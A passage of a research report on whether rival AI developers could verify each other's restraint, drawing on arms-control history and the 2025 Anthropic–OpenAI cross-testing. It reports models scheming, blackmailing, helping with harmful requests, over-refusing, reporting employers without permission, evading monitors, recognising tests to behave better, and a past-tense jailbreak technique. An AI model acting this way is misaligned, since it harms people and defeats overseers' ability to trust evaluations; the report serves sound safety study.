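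The experiment may have made later decisions to halt nuclear testing easier, but it doesn't seem to have been the main cause of any of them. Two accidental releases of radiation in 1989 started a protest movement in Kazakhstan, and the authorities there closed the Semipalatinsk test site in 1991. Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to Soviet testing that October, and France announced one the following April. Congress imposed a US moratorium in September 1992 despite the Bush administration's resistance.

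Outsiders were also inspecting Soviet testing before the rival governments agreed on how to do it themselves. In 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. In 1987, members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey continue the work with twelve stations. The White House rejected the plan while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from inside the Soviet Union. A government that didn't want tighter limits could ignore inspection by outsiders.

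### Britain and Germany before 1914

Britain tried and failed to get this kind of access to Germany's shipyards when the two countries were racing to build battleships before the First World War. In 1908, Germany increased its program to four large warships a year. British officials then learned that German shipyards had begun work on some orders early, and they warned Parliament that Germany could have 17 of the new battleships by 1912. Britain ordered eight in 1909, twice as many as the government had first planned, but Germany fell well short of the British forecast.

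Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, wanted the British and German navies to exchange information and let each other's attachés visit shipyards to see how many ships were under construction. Germany declined. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German naval program, had already published it in law and didn't think Britain had any right to check it. He also expected the fleet to be vulnerable until it was large enough to deter Britain, which gave him little reason to open the yards. German chancellors were more willing to talk, but they wanted Britain to promise to stay neutral in a European war.

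The British returned to the idea in 1910, and Germany accepted an exchange of information in principle. The two governments were still negotiating the details when the Agadir crisis over Morocco damaged relations in the summer of 1911. In February 1912, the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to seek a broader agreement. His mission failed because the two governments could not agree on neutrality or on a new German plan to expand the fleet.

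Shipyard visits might have prevented some of the panic in 1909. They could not have settled the underlying dispute, because Germany was trying to build a fleet that would threaten Britain. The German challenge faded before 1914 without inspection, partly because the army needed the money. The failed talks also suggest that a rival is likely to refuse a review if it is behind and hopes to catch up before anyone can stop it.

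### What happened when relations worsened

In the 1990s, a series of agreements known as the Vienna Document extended the Stockholm rules and lowered the thresholds for notice and observation. They kept Stockholm's exemption for exercises that commanders called without warning their own troops. States did not have to announce these exercises in advance, or invite observers if they lasted less than 72 hours. From 2013, Russia held large exercises of this kind. In 2017, Russia and Belarus said that a joint exercise would involve 12,700 troops, just below the 13,000 that would have required them to invite observers. Western governments believed the real number was much higher.

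In February 2022, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the forces gathering near its border. Russia didn't answer, and it invaded later that month. Russia's silence was informative, but the document's rules couldn't restrain a government that had already decided on war. Puscas lists selective implementation, deception and changes in domestic politics among the common problems with confidence-building measures.

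Other agreements broke down too. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, but the United States left it in 2020 and Russia left in 2021. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of developing a banned missile. By the American account, Russia began testing that missile years after the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. This is some evidence that inspections had helped deter cheating, although Russia's relations with the West had also worsened by then.

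New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Both governments still said they would continue to respect the treaty's main limits, which expired in February 2026, but without inspections neither could be as sure as before that the other was doing so.

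### Peer review among nuclear plant operators

Nuclear plant operators, who are not in a race, have reviewed each other's safety for more than 40 years. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. It sends teams that include staff from other utilities to inspect each plant, usually about every two years. INPO keeps its reports confidential but grades the plants and shares the results with the industry's chief executives. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

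In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster and before the Soviet Union collapsed, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which organizes peer reviews of nuclear plant safety around the world. Political rivals can therefore review each other's safety when they have a strong common interest in preventing accidents.

That interest was unusually strong because an accident at one plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them. The operators also had less to fear from sharing, because most American utilities were regional monopolies when INPO began and visitors from another utility couldn't use what they learned to take customers. They were also running established designs rather than competing to build a more powerful reactor first.

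INPO also needed help from the government. It had criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the federal regulator shut the plant down in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then pressured the utility's board, and senior executives left.

Peer review also did not lead the nuclear industry to produce less. American reactors ran at less than 60% of their capacity around 1980 and have averaged about 90% since the early 2000s. Better management probably made them both safer and more productive. Likewise, a review that helps an AI developer prevent accidents could be very worthwhile and still let it move faster.

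### Did inspection cause restraint?

Some strategists think agreements between rivals mostly reflect relations that have already improved. Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control is possible only when countries don't really need it, because the hostility that makes it desirable also prevents them from agreeing. The failed Anglo-German talks, Grinevsky's comment about the new leadership and the decline of the Vienna Document all fit this view. So do the parallel announcements of autumn 1991, through which Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons without inspections.

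A National Defense University history of the Helsinki process also puts political change first, but identifies a different change. Its foreword describes how negotiators achieved military cooperation as they came to agree on human rights. On this account, inspection was one result of a wider process that had made governments less hostile.

Kydd's theory of reassurance gives inspection a larger role. In later work, Kydd treats the INF Treaty as one of the costly signals that persuaded the West of Gorbachev's good intentions. A government that only wanted to look peaceful would have been less willing to destroy more than twice as many missiles as its rival and let foreign inspectors watch. But giving up the missiles was a much larger sacrifice than accepting the inspections, so the treaty is better evidence that real concessions reassure a rival than that inspections do.

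People who took part in the Joint Verification Experiment argue instead that its main achievement was personal contact. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, valued this more than any monitoring technique. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Science Collaboration* links the experiment to visits between weapons laboratories in 1990 and 1991, and then to joint scientific work. Scientists from the two countries later worked together to protect Russian nuclear materials. Yet Hecker recalls that when he asked to visit the Soviet laboratories in 1990, the Energy Department showed no interest. Washington began to take cooperation seriously only after the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 raised fears about what would happen to Soviet weapons.

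These cases suggest that inspection rarely makes governments willing to hold back, but it does seem to help those that already want a limit to agree on one and keep to it, as it did with the INF Treaty. It can also build relationships that become useful once political leaders are ready. There are only a handful of cases, most of them from the same few years and involving the same two countries, so they can't rule out a larger effect.

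### Which conditions hold for AI developers?

Cold War inspectors counted troops and missiles and measured explosions in kilotons. AI inspectors could count computing clusters, but capability and algorithmic progress are harder to measure. The United States and the Soviet Union disputed test yields for more than a decade even though they had agreed on the unit and the limit, and AI companies have not yet agreed on a unit or a limit.

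The INF Treaty and the Joint Verification Experiment each involved only two governments, which controlled everything under inspection. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, few enough for an agreement to be practical. But the group can grow, and a newcomer or a Chinese developer would not be party to the agreement. In the Stockholm Document, 35 states agreed to inspections, but only on terms that restricted them very little.

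The leaders of several AI companies have called for slower progress since September 2026, and Anthropic has postponed a training run. This suggests more political will than Britain and Germany had in 1909, but far less than the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1987, when both were ready to destroy weapons they had already paid for. Companies also answer to investors, who may not share their executives' views.

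Peer review in the nuclear industry was based on a shared stake in avoiding accidents. This partly holds for AI, since a serious accident at one developer could bring strict regulation for all of them. But unlike nuclear utilities, AI companies compete directly for customers and might gain some from a rival's embarrassment.

Inspections between rivals took a long time to arrange. Governments took eleven years to get from Helsinki to Stockholm and sixteen to ratify the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Even the Joint Verification Experiment, which both leaders supported, took eleven months from the first proposal to the first explosion. Anthropic's postponement in November was for at least six weeks. Companies that wanted to verify a pause that short would need to agree on the inspections before it began.

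## What the 2025 Anthropic–OpenAI exercise let each company learn

Mutual review can justify trust only if it produces evidence that a rival is keeping its commitments. Competing AI developers first publicly attempted it in June and early July 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Both companies have long since replaced those models, so the scores are of little use for judging today's AI, but the exercise still shows what a company can learn about a rival by testing its models.

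### How the companies tested each other

Each company ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models. They accessed the models through the API, the interface that outside programmers use to build a model into their own software, and each relaxed some of the filters around its models so that the filters wouldn't block the tests. Bowman and colleagues, who ran Anthropic's side, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI compared the same six models. To reduce the risk of major misunderstandings, the companies exchanged results before publishing them on August 27.

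Anthropic's most laborious test used an automated auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 that doesn't refuse harmful requests. The auditor invented a situation, played the user, and recorded how the model being tested behaved over a long conversation. It worked from 250 short prompts, each describing something to try. In one, the auditor posed as a partner in a wealth management firm and let an AI adviser discover that new instructions would soon favor high-risk investments for every client.

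The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 also scored them, almost always blind to which model it was judging. This was a sensible precaution because a competitor has an interest in giving its rival low scores.

OpenAI tested four things:

- instruction hierarchy, or whether a model sticks to its operator's rules when a user pushes it to break them
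- jailbreaks, or whether it resists prompts that try to trick it into giving harmful answers
- hallucination, or how often it states falsehoods as facts
- scheming, which includes lying, underperforming on purpose and gaming a task

The scheming tests put each model in 13 situations, 100 times per situation. In one, a supervisor gives the model access to a restricted tool on the condition that the model promises not to use it, and the model then finds that the tool would produce a much better result. OpenAI designed these tests with Apollo Research, which it later chose as one of its outside assessors.

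### What the tests found

Anthropic didn't find any of the models seriously misaligned, although all six did something worrying in at least some simulated situations. o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's best public models or better on most of Anthropic's tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, and were often willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests when their background instructions encouraged cooperation. Models agreed to help with tasks such as shopping for nuclear materials on the dark web, making bombs and planning attacks on sporting events. Usually the simulated user only had to ask. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more, and Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

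Some of the results were unflattering to Anthropic. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to encourage users who seemed delusional. Claude Opus 4 was also slightly more likely than the others to report a fictional employer's wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. In another test, the Claude models succeeded significantly more often than OpenAI's at carrying out a harmful side task without a monitoring system noticing, mostly because they were better at using the tools in Anthropic's test setup.

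Even o3 had weaknesses. It refused requests inappropriately in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. In a fictional scenario where models could blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9% of trials and o4-mini in 1%. Bowman and colleagues had to modify the scenario for these two models, so their figures aren't comparable with other models' figures.

OpenAI's report was also mixed. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly on a test of keeping a password secret from the user, and the two Claude models were the best at obeying their operator's instructions when a user's requests conflicted with them. The Claude models were weaker on jailbreaks. The main jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. The Claude models were most vulnerable when a question was rephrased in the past tense. For example, both answered a question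 about which tactics for promoting racism had been most effective in the past, while o3 and o4-mini declined.

The companies' models differed most in how they handled questions they might get wrong. Without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of factual questions. They made very few false statements on a test about real people. OpenAI's o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers on that test, but also more false ones. OpenAI's o4-mini did worst on a second set of factual questions.

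Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest scheming rates. Claude Opus 4 schemed more often when it reasoned before answering, and o4-mini schemed about as often. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models overall.

Neither company seems to have learned anything alarming about its own models. OpenAI said the problems Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities. It also valued the tests in areas it didn't usually examine, such as whistleblowing. Anthropic said OpenAI's results gave it new evidence about its models' limitations, and that testing OpenAI's models had helped it improve its own tools.

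### Whether the scores were comparable

A company that tests a rival's model uses methods built for its own. Anthropic had optimized its test setup for Claude, and the setup required OpenAI's models to call tools by writing text in an unfamiliar format. As a result, GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of conversations. Tests designed around weaknesses in the tester's own models can also make those models look worse than a rival's. Anthropic had built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems, and OpenAI had developed almost all of its scheming scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller reasoning models.

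The grading was unreliable too. OpenAI's automated grader gave the Claude models slightly lower scores than o3 and o4-mini on the main jailbreak test, but when OpenAI's researchers read the answers themselves, they concluded that grading errors caused most of the gap. One prompt asked what a landlord who disliked babies, old people and people with disabilities could tell prospective tenants instead of saying so. Claude Opus 4 ignored the premise and listed lawful criteria, such as income and rental history, but the grader marked the answer as a failure.

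Both companies warned readers not to treat the results as exact comparisons. This limits how useful the results are for commitments like Anthropic's conditional promise to match its competitors' protections. Anthropic would need to know whose protections were better, and the 2025 tests couldn't establish this even for models already on sale.

### What neither company could see

The exercise covered only public models, which put it on the lowest of the four rungs of access. Neither company saw the other's unreleased models, how it trained them, how it used them internally or how well it protected them from theft. The tests also left out finished products such as ChatGPT, which can have extra instructions and filters.

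Access wasn't quite equal either. OpenAI could read at least some of the reasoning that the Claude models wrote before answering, and quoted passages of it. Anthropic couldn't run tests that required reading the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. One company can therefore end up knowing more than the other even when the terms are reciprocal.

The exercise could have helped check a promise about how a public model behaves, such as refusing to explain how to build a bomb. It couldn't have verified any commitment about pace, whether a limit on computing power, a delay before the next training run or a pause in using AI to do research. Anthropic's researchers tested OpenAI's models in early summer 2025, but they couldn't have learned from those tests how soon OpenAI would replace the models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, after Anthropic had finished testing and before either company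 published its results. Anthropic had also released Claude Opus 4.1 by the time the results came out.

A racing company could therefore pass as easily as one holding back, so passing gave its rival no evidence of restraint.

In the exercise, each company let a competitor publish criticism of its models and also published unflattering results about its own models, which suggests some good faith. But this probably did them little harm, because each could say that its newer model had already improved on the problems.

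### The dispute over access

The exercise didn't settle the companies' commercial differences. Soon after the tests, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, citing a rule in its terms of service against using Claude to improve competing products, according to Zeff.

The dispute shows that a review is fragile when the company under review can withdraw the reviewer's access. Testing a rival's model is also hard to distinguish from competing with it, because both can involve asking the model thousands of questions and studying the answers. A company that received a harsh review could cut off the reviewer and cite its terms of service, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the complaint was genuine.

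Still, the two companies published their results as planned, and their researchers evidently trusted each other enough to run a limited set of tests. A joint slowdown would require executives who compete for the same customers to trust each other far more than that.

### Talks about a second round

OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have repeated the exercise, though they discussed doing so. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had come close to a formal agreement. 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, a Taiwanese summary, attributes the story to one unnamed person, who said the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding deal earlier in the year. It was unclear whether they had completed the deal, and neither company commented.

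Other accounts disagree about what happened next. Rai described the companies as still negotiating, while Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, said they had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan was relying on another program's summary of the reporting, so this is weak evidence that the companies abandoned it.

A binding contract could have prevented a repeat of the access dispute by giving each company a testing right that the other couldn't simply withdraw. But the contract would have excluded unreleased models, so neither company would have learned more about the other's pace of development than it did from the 2025 exercise.

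Ehsan describes a fear that a tester could use a strong model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice known as distillation. The companies' promise not to keep each other's data addresses this fear. But it could also weaken the review, depending on how strictly the companies applied it, because a reviewer that had to delete a model's answers couldn't recheck them if the other company disputed its findings, or compare them with the next version's.

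Legal liability may be another obstacle. Musk supports testing by rivals, but Ehsan quotes him as saying that if a company released a model after a rival had raised a red flag, "the liability in that case would be enormous." A written warning would give future plaintiffs evidence that the company knew of the danger. That could strengthen voluntary reviews by making a rival's findings harder to ignore, but it also gives a company's lawyers a good reason to advise against inviting the review. Ehsan concludes that mutual testing will probably have to be compulsory, because otherwise a company can avoid the risk by declining to take part.

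OpenAI's wider talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September seemed to be about cooperating on safety, with no broader agreement to slow down, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

In 2025, Bowman and colleagues wrote that closely coordinated exercises would be a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take so much organizing. They thought it would be easier to expand testing by publishing materials for anyone to use. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run and was more enthusiastic about labs holding each other accountable. Developers can train their models to pass published tests, however, which makes those tests less useful for verification. A rival's private tests are harder to prepare for, at least the first time the rival uses them.

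### Models that recognize tests

Companies could repeat the exercise with harder tests and unreleased models. The results still might not distinguish safe developers from unsafe ones, because some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result.

OpenAI's report includes examples of both companies' models suspecting that they were being tested. In the scenario with the restricted tool, Claude Opus 4 reasoned that "this might be a test of decision-making under pressure." When o3 received a programming task it could not complete honestly, it decided that the task was probably a trap and that it should escalate the problem instead of cheating. OpenAI acknowledged that this awareness makes the results harder to interpret. A model that behaves well because it suspects a trap might not behave well in real use.

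In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Both did better when the material showed an AI agent carrying out a task, the kind of situation that scheming tests rely on.

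Models also seem to behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained o3 to avoid covert rule-breaking, and the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they found evidence that models break rules less when they believe they are being tested, so they couldn't rule out that this explained part of the improvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often than before.

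To see how much this could weaken a review, suppose an unsafe model misbehaves in 40% of scenarios it thinks are real and never misbehaves when it recognizes a test. The table gives the chance that a reviewer sees it misbehave at least once.

| Share of tests the model recognizes | 10 scenarios | 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 89% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 34% | 98% |
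| 99% | 4% | 33% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Adding scenarios helps as long as the model fails to recognize some of them as tests. The table's figures are calculated as if the model's chance of recognizing each test were independent, which is optimistic. If some detail reveals that a scenario is a test, the model may recognize it every time, so running the same 13 scenarios 100 times each is much less informative than running 1,300 different ones. The calculation also treats one failure as enough to identify an unsafe model. But every model did something worrying in Anthropic's 2025 tests, so a reviewer would have to compare failure rates, which requires more data and better grading.

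Even a reliable test of a model can give a wrong impression of its developer. A careful company could unknowingly build a model that hides its faults, and a careless one could build a safe model by luck. In the 2025 exercise, each company also knew that its rival was testing it and had changed its filters to help. A dishonest company in that position could send the reviewer's questions to a safer model than the one its customers use. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

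Reviewers can make a model less likely to recognize a test by using realistic material, such as tasks copied from ordinary use. They can also read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. Anthropic couldn't read o3's reasoning in 2025, so it couldn't tell how much of o3's good behavior depended on recognizing the tests. Reading the reasoning doesn't always work, though. OpenAI found that o3's reasoning was usually explicit when it planned to lie, while Claude Opus 4's reasoning often avoided words associated with deception even as it deceived someone.

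Longer tests may catch behavior that short ones miss. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic warned in November 2026 that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how models behave in practice, and called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops. Anthropic's automated auditor had already done this in 2025, so longer conversations alone are unlikely to solve the problem of recognition. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, notes that many questions remain about the science behind outside testing.

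A reviewer could test the developer's safeguards instead of relying on the model's good behavior. Kumari describes work of this kind that OpenAI published in October 2026. OpenAI checked whether its monitors would catch past and staged incidents, some of which involved advanced agents trying to evade the monitors or switch them off. If a monitor catches an agent that is trying to evade it, the result is useful whether or not the agent usually behaves well. A rival could run the same kind of test, but it would need access to the company's internal systems, as some outside assessors now have at OpenAI, and it would learn which attacks got through.

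## How competitors react to learning they are ahead or behind

The formal models predict that disclosure is most dangerous when it reveals a close race, but they assume that each company works out its best response correctly. Real companies might panic when they fall behind, or keep rushing when they are far ahead.

### A laboratory race

The most direct evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished the experiment. Each played a company racing one other company to develop a technology.

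In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more points immediately, whatever the rival did.

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

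Winners who had chosen Unsafe development risked a "setback" that wiped out their earnings from the race. A winner who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and one who chose it half the time faced half that risk. Losers faced no risk of a setback.

These rules gave players a strong incentive to take a small risk. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step. Even in the 90% group, that choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback and raises the player's expected earnings to about 99 points.

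From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They added the 10% group after players in the first two groups behaved differently from what their model had predicted. Players' appetite for risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, didn't predict how they raced.

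In a further search of the data, the clearest pattern was that players tended to copy each other. For example, if a player who had just chosen Safe had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe next when the rival had also chosen Safe, that chance was about 65% when the rival had chosen Unsafe.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next. If players who were level had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, the chance was about 57% for a player one step behind and 43% for a player one step ahead. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out players' first-round choices.

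The pattern also reversed among players who had just chosen Unsafe. The further ahead they were, the more likely they were to choose it again. This may be because reckless players tend to get ahead, so recklessness could cause a lead as well as result from one. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading their results as cause and effect.

A simulation of players who imitate successful strategies reproduced the overall difference between the groups. But its strategies either never changed or copied the rival's last move. None responded to who was ahead, so the simulation can't confirm that falling behind makes people reckless.

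The experiment is also limited as evidence about mutual review. Both players could see each other's progress throughout, so it shows how people behave when they know their position, but not how they react to learning it. To test the effect of disclosure, researchers would need to hide the rival's progress from some players for at least part of the race.

The rules also protected players who were behind, since only a winner could suffer a setback. An AI company that trails its rivals can still cause a serious accident, and unlike a setback in the game, the accident may harm people outside the company. The players had a few pounds at stake and no colleagues, customers or regulators to answer to. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that companies would become less careful on learning they were behind, and somewhat better evidence that carelessness spreads between competitors.

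### The missile gap

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the American missile build-up of the late 1950s to show the danger of secrecy. The case is also useful for studying disclosure, because the United States eventually learned the truth and announced it.

American fears of a missile gap had rested on thin evidence. Roswell Gilpatric, who became deputy secretary of defense in 1961, told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that earlier estimates reflected Soviet goals and plans instead of actual capabilities (Digital Commonwealth, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*, 1986). He said that by February or March 1961, he and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had concluded that the United States was ahead. McNamara told reporters so at an informal meeting, which embarrassed the White House because Kennedy had campaigned on the gap the year before.

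On October 21, 1961, after new intelligence estimates had confirmed the American lead, Gilpatric announced it in a speech in Hot Springs, Virginia. He claimed that even after a Soviet first strike, the United States could hit back at least as hard. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, American officials also briefed NATO allies, with pictures, so that the details would reach Moscow. In a 1986 interview held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Gilpatric said the speech was partly meant to influence the Soviet Union in the dispute over access to Berlin. Two days after the speech, the Soviet defense minister told a party congress that the threat "does not frighten us."

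Khrushchev already knew how few long-range missiles he had. He learned from the speech that the Americans knew too, so he could no longer bluff. The following spring, he decided to put missiles in Cuba, from which his more numerous shorter-range weapons could reach American cities.

Historians disagree about how much the disclosure influenced this decision. An article on Weapons and Warfare describes the missiles as a gamble to correct the strategic imbalance. On that view, Gilpatric's speech probably mattered because it exposed that imbalance. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives more weight to Khrushchev's belief that Kennedy was weak, formed after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion and the Vienna summit, both months before the speech. Khrushchev himself said he wanted to protect Cuba from another invasion.

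These explanations are compatible. Khrushchev could have wanted to protect Cuba and correct the imbalance while believing that Kennedy would not stop him. The speech may have increased his sense of urgency, but he would have faced a growing American arsenal even without it.

Domestic politics helped keep the United States building missiles after it learned that it was ahead of the Soviet Union. Some of Kennedy's advisers thought a few hundred land-based missiles would be enough, but McNamara settled on about 1,000, partly because he doubted that Congress would accept fewer.

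### The Manhattan Project

The United States had also ignored reassuring news about a rival during the Second World War. It began work on the atomic bomb largely because physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944, the American intelligence mission Alsos found the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker's papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany wasn't close to building a bomb. Some officials wanted more proof, and the mission found it in the spring of 1945, when it reached Germany's unfinished experimental reactor.

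The Manhattan Project continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Los Alamos laboratory at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb, but almost no one followed him. Most of his colleagues didn't know what Alsos had found, so the fact that they stayed that winter is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to the news. But they also stayed after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, later testified that they had never worked harder to speed up the project than in the months after the surrender.

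By then, the government had other reasons to continue. It was still at war with Japan, it had spent almost $2 billion, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. An AI developer that found its closest rival far behind might also keep going, because it had investors to repay or was worried about a third company.

Germany's ignorance of American plans may have helped keep the race from getting worse. In 1942, German officials doubted that anyone could build an atomic bomb in time to affect the war, so they kept their program small. If they had known how much the Americans were about to spend, they might have tried harder, although they probably lacked the resources to succeed.

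### Code red at Google and OpenAI

AI companies have reacted quickly to bad news about their competitive position. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared a "code red," and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten Google's search engine (Goldman 2025). Google had already built a chatbot called LaMDA but had been reluctant to release it widely, partly because mistakes could damage the company's reputation. In February 2023, Google announced a public chatbot, Bard.

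The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google had reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help build and release new AI products. The following month, the newspaper reported that Google planned to reconsider how much risk it would accept when releasing AI, and had set up a faster process for reviewing whether products were fair and ethical. This is the clearest example here of an AI developer loosening its precautions because it had fallen behind. However, the reviews concerned ordinary product harms more than catastrophic ones, and a company might protect its most important safety work for longer.

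Three years later, OpenAI was the one reacting to a competitor's release. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and the model beat OpenAI's on several industry benchmarks. About two weeks later, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a code red, the highest of OpenAI's three levels of urgency. Jacobs's *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT* reports that Altman encouraged temporary transfers to the ChatGPT team and set up a daily call for those in charge of improving it. OpenAI delayed work on advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Altman said these projects were not canceled (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

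The delayed projects named in these reports were all commercial. It is unclear whether OpenAI also moved safety staff or shortened the tests on its next model. One of Altman's goals was for ChatGPT to answer a wider range of questions without refusing, which could make it more useful or weaken its safeguards, depending on which questions it starts answering.

Altman was worried about more than benchmarks. Gemini's monthly users had grown from 450 million in July to 650 million in October, according to Jacobs. Castanet's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares 'code red' to improve ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI was unprofitable and had committed more than $1 trillion to its computing suppliers. A confidential review that showed Altman the same benchmark scores before any customers had left might have caused less alarm.

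OpenAI's code red probably didn't produce its next model. In the memo declaring the code red, Altman told staff that a new reasoning model, which he said was ahead of Gemini 3 in internal tests, would be ready the following week. OpenAI must have already done most of the work on it.

Changes in testing time are another sign of how competition affects safety. OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023, when the company was well ahead. In April 2025, when OpenAI had much closer competitors, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate some of its newer models. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Frequent, smaller releases may also need less testing than a big new model, so the loss of OpenAI's lead is only one possible explanation.

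### What rivals already know

A review can cause such reactions only if it reveals something new, and companies already know roughly how their released models compare. The research organization Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of model capability. GPT-4 led this index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks each.

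The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but companies overtook each other less often than that, because Epoch AI counts models and a company can overtake itself. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until the company's own o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so OpenAI stayed ahead for more than six months.

Many of the leads are also too small to mean much. The news site ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. Later figures from Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, with both scores uncertain by several points. The index shows that the two companies are close, but not which is ahead.

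Even the gap that prompted OpenAI's code red was fairly small. Gemini 3 Pro scored about three points higher than OpenAI's best model at the time. Ten days after Altman's memo, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and narrowly regained the lead.

Companies can also compare particular skills, including dangerous ones, without access to each other's systems. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%, so both companies could tell they were close.

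Much less is public about unreleased models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model that could perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, but it didn't plan to release that model for months. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney describe it as increasingly normal for companies to keep unreleased systems that are considerably more capable than those the public can use.

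Sometimes a company announces such a model before releasing it. Anthropic approved Claude Mythos Preview for internal use in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), it announced in April that the model could find software vulnerabilities without human help and that partner organizations were already using it to find and fix bugs. The law firm Cravath (2026) puts the number of partners at more than 40.

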